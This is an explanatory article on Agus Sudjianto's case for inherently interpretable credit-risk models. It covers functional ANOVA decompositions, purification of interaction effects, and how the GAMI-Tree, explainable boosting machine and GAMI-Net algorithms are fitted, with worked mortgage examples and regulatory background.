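# Agus Sudjianto's functional ANOVA view of interpretability and the GAMI-Tree model

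## Why Sudjianto prefers models that can be read directly

Agus Sudjianto is an engineer and former bank executive who works on machine learning for lending and other heavily regulated decisions. He holds that a bank should build an inherently interpretable model, one whose own structure shows how each input affects the output, rather than fit an opaque model and explain it afterwards. One structure he and his colleagues favour is the low-order functional ANOVA (fANOVA) model, which adds together a constant, a curve for each variable, and a surface for each of a few pairs of variables. ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, is an older statistical method that splits variation into separate effects. GAMI-Tree, an algorithm that Sudjianto's colleagues at Wells Fargo published in 2022, fits such a model with many small decision trees.

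In GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, an interview from shortly after he joined the software company H2O.ai, Sudjianto recalled that there were no machine learning jobs when he took his doctorate in the field, so he designed V6 and V8 engines for Ford. He moved to Bank of America around 2004, later to Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, and then to Wells Fargo, where he ran model risk. He still draws on his engine work when he talks about models, and wants banks to test a credit model to failure, as engineers test an engine in a Minnesota winter and in Death Valley.

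GARP's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice of a risk managers' meeting in Charlotte that May, describes Sudjianto as an adviser to McKinsey, a senior vice president for risk and technology at H2O.ai, and the founder of MoDeVa.ai, a platform for building and testing interpretable models. He has also been Executive in Residence at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where he led a workshop for the Center for TAIMing AI in July 2025.

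### What a bank's validator has to establish

A model validator checks a bank's model independently of the people who built it. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, divide the job into conceptual soundness (whether the data, assumptions and design suit the model's purpose), outcome analysis (whether the predictions match what happened, and where they fail) and ongoing monitoring. Interpretability matters most for conceptual soundness. For example, a validator expects a lower credit score to raise the predicted chance of default, and needs a way to check that it does so in the model.

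SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011, was the main American text on this work for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept the same three components of validation. They mention "interpretability measures" and benchmarking against other models under conceptual soundness, as options that may be more practical for some models than evaluating theoretical construction. They express no preference between readable models and explanation after the fact. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning models for credit but excludes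 generative and agentic AI.

The change removes one piece of support for Sudjianto's case. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) quoted a handbook booklet in which the OCC told examiners to check whether a bank's model ratings take explainability into account. The OCC rescinded that booklet in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day in April, though the agencies also announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI.

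Lending law also supports his preference. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give applicants specific reasons for turning them down. Sudjianto and Zhang cited a 2022 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau held that using an opaque algorithm does not excuse a creditor from this requirement.

### Main effects, interactions and the GAMI model

A model might predict mortgage default from two variables, the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's price). Such models usually add effects on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In this invented example, the constant is −3, which corresponds to a 5% chance of default. A credit score of 620 adds 0.8, and a loan-to-value ratio of 95% adds 0.6. These two contributions are main effects, because each depends on one variable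 alone. A model with only a constant and main effects is a generalized additive model (GAM). For this borrower, it gives log-odds of −1.6, or about a 17% chance of default.

But suppose weak credit and a thin deposit are worse together than the sum of their separate effects, so the model adds 0.3 for the combination. This is a pairwise interaction, the part of the output that depends on two variables jointly and that no sum of their main effects can reproduce. The total rises to −1.3, a probability of about 21%.

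A GAMI model, short for generalized additive model with interactions, contains only terms of these kinds. With the constant written out, the form that Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, use is

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $g_0$ is the constant, $g_j$ is the main effect of variable $x_j$, and $g_{jk}$ is the interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$. Other researchers call the same class GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, $g$ is the log-odds. A full functional ANOVA would go on to three-variable terms and beyond. The GAMI model stops at pairs because a person can look at a curve or a heat map, and cannot look at a function of four variables. In practice the algorithms also keep only the most useful pairs, so that a model with 20 variables and 10 interactions comes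 to 20 curves and 10 heat maps, which a validator can go through one by one. The formula alone does not fix how much of an effect belongs in the curves and how much in the surface; that takes a further condition.

### The argument for constraining the model

The first premise is that post hoc explanations, which an analyst computes after fitting the model, are approximations and can mislead. Some summarize the model, such as a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one variable changes. Hu and colleagues object that a low-dimensional summary of a complicated function may hide what matters. Other tools approximate the model with a simpler one. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model around a single case, and that model may not behave like the original.

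SHAP is probably the best known of these tools. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post critical of such methods on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, defines a variable's SHAP value as its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of variables. In the loan example, with independent variables and effects centred on zero, SHAP would split the interaction evenly and report 0.95 for credit score and 0.75 for loan-to-value. Both figures are right by SHAP's definition, but a reader couldn't tell from them that credit score counts for more when the deposit is small.

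Sudjianto's second premise is that some decisions carry high stakes. In the abstract of a 2021 NYU talk, *Machine Learning in Banking*, he observed that banks were becoming comfortable using opaque models with explainers for low-risk purposes, and asked whether anyone could trust the explainers in high-risk ones such as credit underwriting. A declined applicant may lose a home or a business. The bank is also at risk because, as he told GDS Link, a lender that approves a loan keeps it through the next recession, so it cannot rely on correcting the model next week. An explanation that is roughly right on average does little for the applicant or the bank.

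The third premise is an empirical claim by Hu and colleagues that, on tabular data (rows of cases and columns of variables, as in a loan file), models with low-order interactions capture most of the structure in many areas. If so, a bank gives up little accuracy by using only curves and pairwise surfaces, and it no longer needs an approximate explanation, because the terms of the model are the explanation. Sudjianto therefore prefers to constrain the model in advance.

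The argument depends mostly on this last premise. Where three-way effects matter, the explanation of a GAMI model still matches the model exactly, but the model describes borrowers poorly. Sudjianto told GDS Link that he considers interpretability "solved" for tabular data and sees no remaining excuse for opaque models there. That claim is stronger than the premise supports, since "many areas" and "most of the structure" leave room for exceptions. He did not extend the claim to language or vision models, which he said are still a challenge.

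He still seems to hold this view. His 2026 biography describes MoDeVa as a platform dedicated to inherently interpretable machine learning. But his work now also covers generative AI, which he considers powerful and very unreliable. He said he joined H2O.ai largely to build tools for testing it.

### What counts as readable

Sudjianto and Zhang conceded in 2021 that interpretability has no common quantitative measure, and they proposed a qualitative checklist instead.

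| Criterion | What makes a model easier to read |
|---|---|
| Additivity | Separate effects that add up to the prediction |
| Sparsity | Few variables and few components |
| Linearity | Straight-line or constant effects |
| Smoothness | Continuous curves without jumps |
| Monotonicity | Effects that only rise, or only fall, where experts expect it |
| Visualizability | Effects that a person can plot |
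| Projection | If the model merges variables into an index, few variables per index and little overlap between indices |
| Segmentation | If the model treats groups of cases differently, few groups |

They scored each item from one star (the model cannot satisfy the constraint) to four (it does so automatically), once for explaining a single prediction and once for explaining the model as a whole. Generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, received four stars overall on both counts. A GAM received three and a half, as did GAMI-Net, a GAMI model in which a small neural network fits each effect. A single decision tree received four stars for individual predictions and two and a half for overall behaviour, because one path down a tree is easy to follow but a large tree is hard to take in. The scores are their own judgements, partly of models they invented, and were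 not tested with readers. They still help locate weaknesses. For example, GAMI-Net has only two stars for monotonicity because its training penalizes a curve that bends the wrong way but doesn't rule it out, and a lender may want that guarantee.

GAMI models are only one way to meet the checklist. The 2021 paper's example is a small neural network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 16,000 mortgages, half of them in default. With the common ReLU activation, such a network is equivalent to a set of linear models, each applying to a different region of the input space, so the authors could read off the exact linear formula for any loan. By 2024 Sudjianto and Zhang were recommending networks of this type for explaining single predictions exactly, and the functional ANOVA form for understanding the whole model.

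Hu and colleagues say they chose that form mainly because most practitioners already know main effects and interactions from linear regression. They add that it is only one of many ways to represent a model, and that it need not recover the original function as a person would write it. Their example is $f(x) = |x_1| \cdot x_2$. If the two variables are independent, with $x_2$ averaging zero and $|x_1|$ averaging $m$, the decomposition consists of a main effect $m x_2$ and an interaction $(|x_1| - m)x_2$. These add up exactly to $f$, but the reader sees a straight line and a surface, which are harder to grasp than the original short product.

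### The defence of post hoc explanation

The best defence of post hoc methods admits that they are approximate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) begins with human experts. In studies that Oh cites, experts' attention often diverges from the reasoning they report, yet people trust them because of their record. Scientists likewise learn from models they know to be simplified. Oh argues that an explanation of an opaque model can justify understanding in the same way, provided that its users state its limits and test what it suggests against evidence. Oh excludes methods that do no better than random attribution from this defence, and acknowledges research in which many popular methods did no better.

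The statistician Christoph Molnar takes a more practical view in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*. He agrees with many criticisms of SHAP and partial dependence plots but sees them mostly as guidance for future research, and he calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism".

Oh's argument applies less well to lending, because Oh is writing about science, where a researcher can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. A declined applicant can't do that. The law entitles the applicant to the reasons for that particular decision, and a method that is right on average may not supply them. However, Sudjianto and Zhang read the rules as requiring post hoc explanations to be accurate, not as banning them, so a lender that could verify each explanation would meet this objection. The objection also has little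 force when no applicant depends on the explanation. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes using SHAP to rank the variables in an opaque model, then training a readable model on the top few. An error in the SHAP ranking may make the readable model less accurate, but it does not give an applicant a false reason for a decision.

Another objection is that "readable" depends on the reader. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that even a GAM may remain opaque to end users such as doctors, who then need an additional layer of explanation. The same is true of loan applicants. They don't receive log-odds curves, so the bank has to turn contributions into stated reasons. In the mortgage example, it must decide whether the 0.3 from the interaction counts against the credit score, the deposit or both. A GAMI model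 makes this last step short and easy to inspect, but the bank still has to do it.

### Who wrote which paper

The Wells Fargo group had itself worked on post hoc explanation. In 2020 Linwei Hu, Jie Chen, Vijayan Nair and Sudjianto published a surrogate method, which explains an opaque model by fitting a simpler tree-based model to it. Three years later Hu and colleagues listed that method among tools that are "only approximations", but GAMI-Tree reuses the method's fast tree-fitting routine.

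Zebin Yang, Aijun Zhang and Sudjianto wrote the 2021 GAMI-Net paper. Hu, Chen and Nair wrote the 2022 GAMI-Tree paper without Sudjianto, but he joined them and Zhang to write the 2023 overview, which presents the same method under the name GAMI-Lin-T. They call the algorithm new in the abstract, but in the body they credit several of its main steps to the 2022 paper. Both papers aim to improve on the explainable boosting machine, which came from work outside the bank by Lou and colleagues in 2013.

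## How credit is divided between main effects and interactions

Many sets of curves and surfaces add up to the same GAMI model. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, where each variable is 0 or 1. In a loan file, $x_1 = 1$ might mark a low credit score and $x_2 = 1$ a small deposit, so $f$ adds one point of risk only when both hold. The obvious description has no main effects and a single interaction. But $f$ also equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus a surface that is 1 whenever at least one condition holds. In that description, a low credit score and a small deposit each have a main effect of one point, and the interaction is negative. Both descriptions give the same predictions in all four cases, but a validator would reach different conclusions from them about whether a low credit score matters by itself.

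Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, showed that the same freedom exists with continuous variables. For example, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ can also be written as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$. If the variables are independent and standard normal, the interaction has a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second. Requiring every term to average zero does not make the division unique, because the function also equals $x_2 + x_1(x_2+1)$, where both terms average zero but $x_1$ has no main effect. When Lengerich and colleagues applied a single convention to additive models trained on several datasets, some effects contradicted those in the original version of the same model.

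### Hierarchical orthogonality

The convention they used, which GAMI-Tree shares, is hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction must be uncorrelated, under the data distribution, with every function of either of its variables alone:

$$E[g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\,u(x_j)] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad E[g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)\,v(x_k)] = 0 \quad\text{for all functions } u, v.$$

The interaction averages zero at each fixed value of either variable. Among borrowers with a credit score of 620, the surface for credit score and loan-to-value ratio must average zero over the ratios those borrowers actually have. If it averaged 0.2, that 0.2 would be an effect of having a score of 620 and would belong in the credit-score curve. The main effects also average zero, so the constant equals the overall mean.

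The two-variable case shows why only one split meets the condition. Suppose two splits of the same function both meet it, and let $D$ be the difference between their interactions. Both splits add up to the same function, so $D$ must be a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. But the condition makes $D$ uncorrelated with every such function, including itself, so it is zero. The main effects could then differ only if some function of $x_1$ always equalled a function of $x_2$. This can happen when the variables determine each other, but if every combination of values occurs, both functions must be constant, and the zero averages rule out nonzero constants.

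The condition gives the following interactions for $x_1x_2$, first when all four cases are equally likely, then when the variables agree 80% of the time (probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4).

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | $f$ | Interaction, equal probabilities | Interaction, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

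In both versions, each main effect is 0.25 when its variable is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The constant is 0.25 with equal probabilities and 0.4 with 80% agreement. In the 80% version, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction at (1, 1) add up to 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.

With equal probabilities, the two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 0.0625, so the interaction accounts for one third of the total of 0.1875. When the variables agree 80% of the time, the interaction's variance is 0.04 out of 0.24, or one sixth. The function is the same, but the variables now usually move together, so their main effects do too. The covariance between the main effects adds 0.075 to the total, and this amount belongs to neither variable alone. The importance of an interaction therefore depends on the borrowers as well as the model, and the effects could rank differently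 if a bank applied the same model to a new market.

### Purification

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, enforce the condition after GAMI-Tree has finished fitting. Fitting main effects and interactions separately does not guarantee it. The algorithm first sums all the trees for a pair of variables into one surface, $g_{jk}$, and evaluates that surface on every training case. It then fits an additive model, $h_j(x_j) + h_k(x_k)$, to the resulting values, using splines (flexible curves built from short polynomial pieces). These two curves are the main-effect part hidden in the interaction. The algorithm subtracts them from the surface and adds them to the main effects:

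$$\tilde g_{jk} = g_{jk} - h_j - h_k, \qquad \tilde g_j = g_j + h_j, \qquad \tilde g_k = g_k + h_k.$$

The sum stays the same, so no prediction changes.

This works because of a standard property of least squares. Let $r$ be what remains of the interaction, and suppose it is still correlated with some function $u$ of one variable, so that $b = E[r\,u]$ is positive. Adding $\lambda u$ to the additive fit would change the squared error by $\lambda^2 E[u^2] - 2\lambda b$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ between 0 and $2b/E[u^2]$. This contradicts the assumption that the fit was already the best one. If $b$ is negative, the same argument applies to $-u$.

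The proof assumes the best fit over all possible curves. Splines with a limited number of pieces can't fit every curve, so the purified interaction may still contain a small part of any main effect too irregular for them to fit. Hu and colleagues say they checked the condition in all their studies and it held.

Lengerich and colleagues reach the same split with a different method. They start from a model that is constant within each cell of a grid, as ordinary trees are, and treat an interaction as a table of numbers. Their algorithm subtracts each row's weighted mean from the row and adds it to the matching main effect, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until all the means are zero. In the equal-probability example, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With 80% agreement, correcting the columns makes the row means nonzero again, so the algorithm needs more passes.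 The entry for (1, 1) starts at 1, moves to 0.2, 0.04 and then 0.136, and eventually converges to 0.1.

GAMI-Tree estimates all these means at once. Its surfaces also contain sloping pieces, which don't reduce exactly to a table, so an additive fit suits them better. The table method is exact for models with constant pieces. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, apply it to ordinary boosted trees to read them as main effects and interactions. Their basic version takes simple averages, as if the data were independent and evenly spread, and they offer weighted averages for data that are not.

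### The "horizon" variable

Purification can change what a validator concludes from a real model. In the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues use 44 variables from a million mortgage records to predict whether a loan will be in trouble, for example through bankruptcy, a short sale or 180 days of missed payments. One variable, "horizon", is the number of quarters between the account snapshot and the date of the prediction. In the purified GAMI-Tree model, horizon is the seventh most important main effect, measured by the standard deviation of each effect over the data. Before purification, it is not in the top ten. The unpurified top ten contains the same variables as the top ten from the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which was also fitted without purification.

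The missing effect was in the interaction between horizon and a flag for early delinquency, which is 1 for 7.7% of observations. In the EBM, the interaction surface rises with horizon even for loans that are not in early delinquency. Because those loans make up over 90% of the data, most of that rise is a main effect of horizon. Purification moves it into the horizon curve and leaves the surface almost flat for these loans. Horizon ranks tenth in GAMI-Net, which only penalizes overlap between main effects and interactions.

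A validator who looked only at the unpurified curves might have concluded that the length of the forecast hardly matters. Nobody knows the true ranking in real mortgage data, so this case is evidence that the convention affects the ranking, but not that the purified ranking is more accurate. The advantage of purification is that two models that make the same predictions on the same data will have the same effects. Hu and colleagues add in the 2023 overview that differences between purified and unpurified effects were small for continuous outcomes and could be larger for yes-or-no outcomes like this one.

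### From effects to Shapley values

Yang and colleagues credit each variable with its main effect plus half of every pairwise interaction that involves it (and a third of every such three-way interaction, if the model has any). They note that this sum is exactly a Shapley value, citing a 2014 proof by the statistician Art Owen.

In the equal-probability example, each variable gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 at (1, 1), and adding the mean of 0.25 brings the total to 1. The usual definition gives the same answer. With no information, the expected value of $f$ is 0.25. Learning first that $x_1 = 1$ raises it to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If $x_2 = 1$ is already known, learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises it from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The average of the two gains is 0.375.

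For a model this small, SHAP needs no sampling or approximation if the variables are independent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, note that the half-and-half rule's match with SHAP values based on conditional expectations depends on that independence. When the two variables agree 80% of the time, the half-and-half rule gives $x_1$ a contribution of 0.05 and $x_2$ one of −0.45 in the case (1, 0), while SHAP with conditional expectations gives 0.2 and −0.6. Both pairs bring the mean of 0.4 down to the model's output of 0, but SHAP's figure for $x_1$ also includes the effect of $x_1 = 1$ making $x_2 = 1$ likely, even though $x_2$ turned out to be 0. The half-and-half figures are still Shapley values, but of a game whose payoffs are set by the decomposition. A bank whose variables are correlated therefore has to say which rule it uses, since the reasons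 it gives an applicant may depend on it.

### Two hard cases

In the 2023 overview, Hu and colleagues raise two functions that test the approach. One is $|x_1| \cdot x_2$, which the decomposition splits into a straight line in $x_2$ and an interaction surface. If the variables are independent and standard normal, the line has a slope of about 0.8 and accounts for 64% of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the other 36%. The variable $x_1$ has no main effect, although it sets the size of $x_2$'s effect in every case. Someone who ranked variables by main effects alone would put $x_1$ last. Reading the curves and the surface together avoids this mistake, because the surface shows the role of $x_1$.

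Their other function, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, is more troublesome. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, their product is close to the square of either one, and a square is a main effect. For standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, hierarchical orthogonality gives $x_1$ the main effect

$$x_1 + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 - 1),$$

and the same for $x_2$. The interaction keeps only what is left of the product.

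| Correlation | Coefficient on $x_1^2$ in the main effect | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.4% |

Hu and colleagues saw this curvature in a simulation with a correlation of 0.5. Five variables had straight-line main effects in the formula that generated the data, but the fitted curves for all five were partly quadratic.

They describe the underlying model as "not identifiable" when correlation is strong. The split is still unique at any correlation below 1, and the curved main effects are correct under the definition. But a validator who sees the credit-score curve bend upwards can't tell whether risk accelerates as scores fall, or whether low scores are risky mainly in combination with something that usually accompanies them. At a correlation of 0.9, the two explanations differ by less than half a percent of the variance,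 so more careful purification would not help. The validator would need data on borrowers whose scores and other characteristics don't go together in the usual way.

### What orthogonality does not cure

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, make a broader version of this objection. They accept that orthogonality constraints stop effects from moving freely between terms, but they are concerned about concurvity, which occurs when a function of one variable is close to a sum of functions of the others. A modeller can then add that function to one curve and subtract its near-copy from the others, and the predictions barely change. Hierarchical orthogonality does not prevent this, because it separates an interaction from its own main effects but not the main effects from one another.

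They demonstrate the problem with neural additive models, which are GAMs with a neural network for each curve. In their simulated data, the outcome depends directly on $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, but $X_5$ is nearly equal to the square of $X_3$. A model with the three correct variables had an average test error of 0.528. When they replaced $X_5$ with $X_3$, the error was 0.539, a difference of about one standard deviation across five runs. An analyst with only the data would have little reason to prefer either model, yet one attributes part of the outcome to $X_5$ and the other attributes it to $X_3$.

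Zhang and colleagues also tested a training penalty that discourages correlation between the curves. In an example with two variables correlated at 0.9, the penalty reduced the linear correlation, but the curves remained nonlinearly dependent, and each variable's separate contribution was still hard to identify. They recommend showing experts several good models instead of one, and being more cautious about describing additive models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

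Their experiments are small, synthetic and limited to main effects, but mortgage data also contain correlated variables. The mortgage file includes a credit score from when the loan began, another from the snapshot date, and three versions of the loan-to-value ratio. Hu and colleagues started with more than 50 variables and removed some of the highly correlated ones to make the model easier to interpret. This is sensible, but by choosing which variables to keep, they settled part of the explanation before they fitted any model.

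Purification describes an existing model, and a declined applicant is entitled to the reasons that model produced, even if another model would have done equally well with different ones. Zhang and colleagues allow that a single identifiable model might be enough for automating decisions. Their objection is much stronger when a bank takes the curves to show what makes borrowers default.

### Recent theory for dependent variables

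For independent variables, the decomposition has had a simple formula since the 1940s. A variable's main effect at each of its values is the average prediction there minus the overall mean. This formula fails when the variables are dependent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree 80% of the time, it gives main effects of 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 0.25 and −0.25, because $x_2$ is usually 1 when $x_1 = 1$, so the average there includes the effect of both. The statisticians Charles Stone and Giles Hooker had shown by 2007 that a unique decomposition still exists under suitable conditions, but it remained difficult to compute.

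Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, estimates the Hoeffding decomposition, another name for functional ANOVA, for tree models whose input distribution is unknown, which he calls an open problem. TreeHFD imposes the orthogonality conditions on the cells that each tree divides the data into, and finds the effects by minimizing a loss function for each tree. He tested it on six normal variables with correlation 0.5 and a function that included the product $x_1x_2$, and reports that it estimates the decomposition accurately. GAMI-Tree avoids much of the difficulty by stopping at pairs and using its own training data as the distribution. TreeHFD extends the idea to standard tree ensembles such as XGBoost and random forests.

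*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for categorical variables. The formula builds each effect from terms equal to plus or minus one divided by the probability of the combination. In the 80% example, the building block for the interaction is 1/0.4 = 2.5 when the variables agree and −1/0.1 = −10 when they differ. Multiplying these by 0.04 gives the 0.1 and −0.4 in the table above. Dividing by the probabilities makes common and rare cases cancel out in every row and column, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. An exact solution is practical up to about 10,000 possible combinations of values.

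The solution is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of values can occur. If two 0/1 variables always agree, a model can assign their entire effect to either one. Ferrere and colleagues think this problem comes from the data and no method of this kind can avoid it, and they choose the simplest description, with main effects first. In a milder example from the mortgage file, a loan can't be in early and late delinquency at once, so only three of the four combinations of those two flags exist, and main effects alone can reproduce any function of them.

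*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends the approach to continuous variables by dividing polynomials by the density of the data, which reduces computing the decomposition to estimating coefficients. The theorem requires the variables to lie in a box where the density never approaches zero. Loan data can easily violate this condition, since few borrowers owe much more than they originally borrowed. Ferrere and colleagues also tried a simple estimator on six public datasets, where main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the predictions of every model they tested. This supports the premise that low-order effects capture most of the structure, though the result describes the fitted models' predictions, not the outcomes themselves.

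Their main stated limitation is that they have not yet analysed how accurate the estimator is or how much data it needs. A bank therefore has no theoretical guide to how far an estimated curve might be from the correct one when the variables are strongly correlated. None of this work resolves the choice between equally accurate models either, because each method starts from a function that has already been chosen.

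## How GAMI-Tree, explainable boosting machines and GAMI-Net fit the model

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), GAMI-Net and GAMI-Tree all fit the main effects first, then shortlist pairs of variables and fit interactions for those pairs only. The shortlist saves time and limits overfitting, since the 44 variables in the mortgage dataset form 946 pairs. The three methods build their curves from different kinds of functions, and only GAMI-Net and GAMI-Tree revise the main effects after fitting the interactions.

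### Explainable boosting machines and FAST

In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) fit each effect by boosting, which adds small trees one at a time so that each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. In the main-effect stage, each tree splits on a single variable and predicts a constant on each side of the split. The algorithm cycles through all the variables repeatedly, and the sum of a variable's trees is a step function.

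A method called FAST then ranks the pairs by how well they explain the residuals, the errors that remain after fitting the main effects. For each pair, FAST cuts each variable once, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the smallest squared error. In the mortgage example, cuts at a credit score of 660 and a loan-to-value ratio of 90% might isolate the borrowers with weak credit and small deposits, whose risk the main effects underestimate.

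FAST is quick because it stores running totals. Once it has the total for one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction, so it can try another pair of cuts without going back through the data. On 10,000 cases with ten variables, it ranked all the pairs in under a second. Grove, a more exact method that compares models with and without each interaction, took almost a week.

EBM next boosts the shortlisted pairs with trees that split on one variable, then split each side separately on the other. Ordinary tree fitting selects the first split before evaluating the second. Once the main effects have converged, no single split reduces the error, so the first split would be close to random. Lou and colleagues therefore evaluate every possible first split together with its best second splits instead.

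The main effects stay fixed during this stage. Lou and colleagues first described a procedure that refits the whole model each time it adds a pair, but they dropped it because it required too much computation on large datasets.

### GAMI-Net

The small neural networks in GAMI-Net take one variable as input for a main effect and two for an interaction. By default each has five hidden layers of 40 nodes, and with ReLU activation the curves are continuous and made of straight pieces. In the 2020 preprint of their 2021 paper *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto objected to the sudden jumps in EBM's curves. In data from a bank's marketing campaign, for example, they could not explain why the EBM's predictions fluctuated sharply for clients over 80.

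They also added three constraints. Under the sparsity constraint, the algorithm ranks the effects by variance, adds them back one at a time, and keeps the shortest list whose error on validation data is within 1% of the best. The heredity constraint allows an interaction only if at least one of its variables has kept a main effect. This leaves fewer pairs for FAST to rank, but it can rule out a real interaction. For example, the product of two independent variables with mean zero has no main effects, so GAMI-Net would consider the pair only if one of the variables also had an effect by itself. Yang and colleagues found that dropping this constraint made little difference to accuracy in their tests.

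The third constraint, marginal clarity, is a penalty on overlap between a main effect $h_j$ and an interaction $f_{jk}$ that involves the same variable:

$$\Omega(h_j, f_{jk}) = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_j(x_{ij})\, f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})\right|.$$

A zero penalty is a weaker condition than hierarchical orthogonality, because the penalty compares the interaction only with the fitted curve, not with every possible curve. For example, if the fitted main effect of a standard normal variable $x_j$ is a straight line, an interaction can contain $x_j^2 - 1$, which is purely a main effect, without any penalty.

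GAMI-Net's training algorithm first trains and prunes the main effects. It then uses FAST to choose pairs of features, and trains and prunes their interactions. Finally, it retrains all the remaining effects together. Yang and colleagues included this last stage because pruning can bias the effects that remain, and because any errors in the main effects carry over to interactions fitted while those effects are held fixed.

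### The two trees in GAMI-Tree

Like explainable boosting machines, GAMI-Tree uses boosting, but its trees are model-based, which means they fit a small regression in each leaf instead of a constant. A sloping line can replace many steps, so the model needs fewer splits and trees, and its curves are less jagged.

A main-effect tree splits on one variable and fits a straight line in that variable in each leaf. For example, it might split credit scores at 680 and fit a steep line below that point and a flatter one above. Adding many such trees together produces a curve with many bends.

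An interaction tree splits on one variable and regresses on the other. It might split at a loan-to-value ratio of 80% and fit a separate credit-score curve on each side. The two variables interact if the curves differ in shape and not just in height, because the loan-to-value main effect can account for a difference in height. By default the curves are linear splines, which can change slope at a few points called knots. Because an interaction tree can also pick up main effects, the algorithm purifies the surfaces at the end.

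### How boosting chooses each tree

Each tree has to reduce the loss, which is squared error for a continuous outcome and log loss for a yes-or-no one. Let $g$ be the current model's output for a case and $T$ the new tree's contribution. Like the popular boosting library XGBoost, GAMI-Tree approximates the loss with a second-order expansion:

$$\ell(y, g + T) \approx \ell(y, g) + G\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}H\,T^2,$$

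where $G$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to $g$. Completing the square shows that the best tree minimizes

$$\sum_i H_i\,\bigl(z_i - T(\mathbf{x}_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad z_i = -\frac{G_i}{H_i}.$$

This is a weighted least-squares problem with the pseudo-response $z$ as the target and $H$ as the weight. It has a direct solution, which makes it practical to fit regressions in the leaves.

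For squared error, $z$ is the ordinary residual. For log loss, if $p$ is the current predicted probability, then $H = p(1-p)$ and $z = (y-p)/(p(1-p))$. A loan with a predicted default probability of 10% has a pseudo-response of $0.9/0.09 = 10$ if it defaults and $-0.1/0.09$, or about −1.1, if it does not. If 20% of such loans in a leaf default, their average pseudo-response is about 1.1. The gap between 10% and 20% is only 0.81 in log-odds, so adding the full average would overshoot. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tree adds only 0.22, and later trees add the rest using updated probabilities.

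At every step of the main-effect stage, GAMI-Tree fits a candidate tree for each variable but adds only the one with the smallest weighted error. The interaction stage does the same with the shortlisted pairs. An irrelevant variable therefore rarely enters the model, whereas EBM's original cycle adds a tree for every variable in turn, whether or not it helps. A stage ends when the validation loss has not improved for a set number of steps, and GAMI-Tree then removes the trees it added in those steps.

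### Choosing the pairs

GAMI-Tree also replaces FAST. For every pair, it fits two interaction trees to the pseudo-response, one splitting on the first variable and the other on the second, and scores the pair by the better fit. If a surface rises and falls several times, its variation can average out within FAST's quadrants, but a tree with up to four leaves and a curve in each is more likely to follow it. The interaction stage can then split on either variable of a chosen pair.

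In the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues recommend these default settings, which they found worked well without much tuning:

| Setting | Default | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.2 | Adds a fifth of each tree's correction, to limit overfitting |
| Trees per stage | Up to 1,000 | Sets a high ceiling, since early stopping decides the number |
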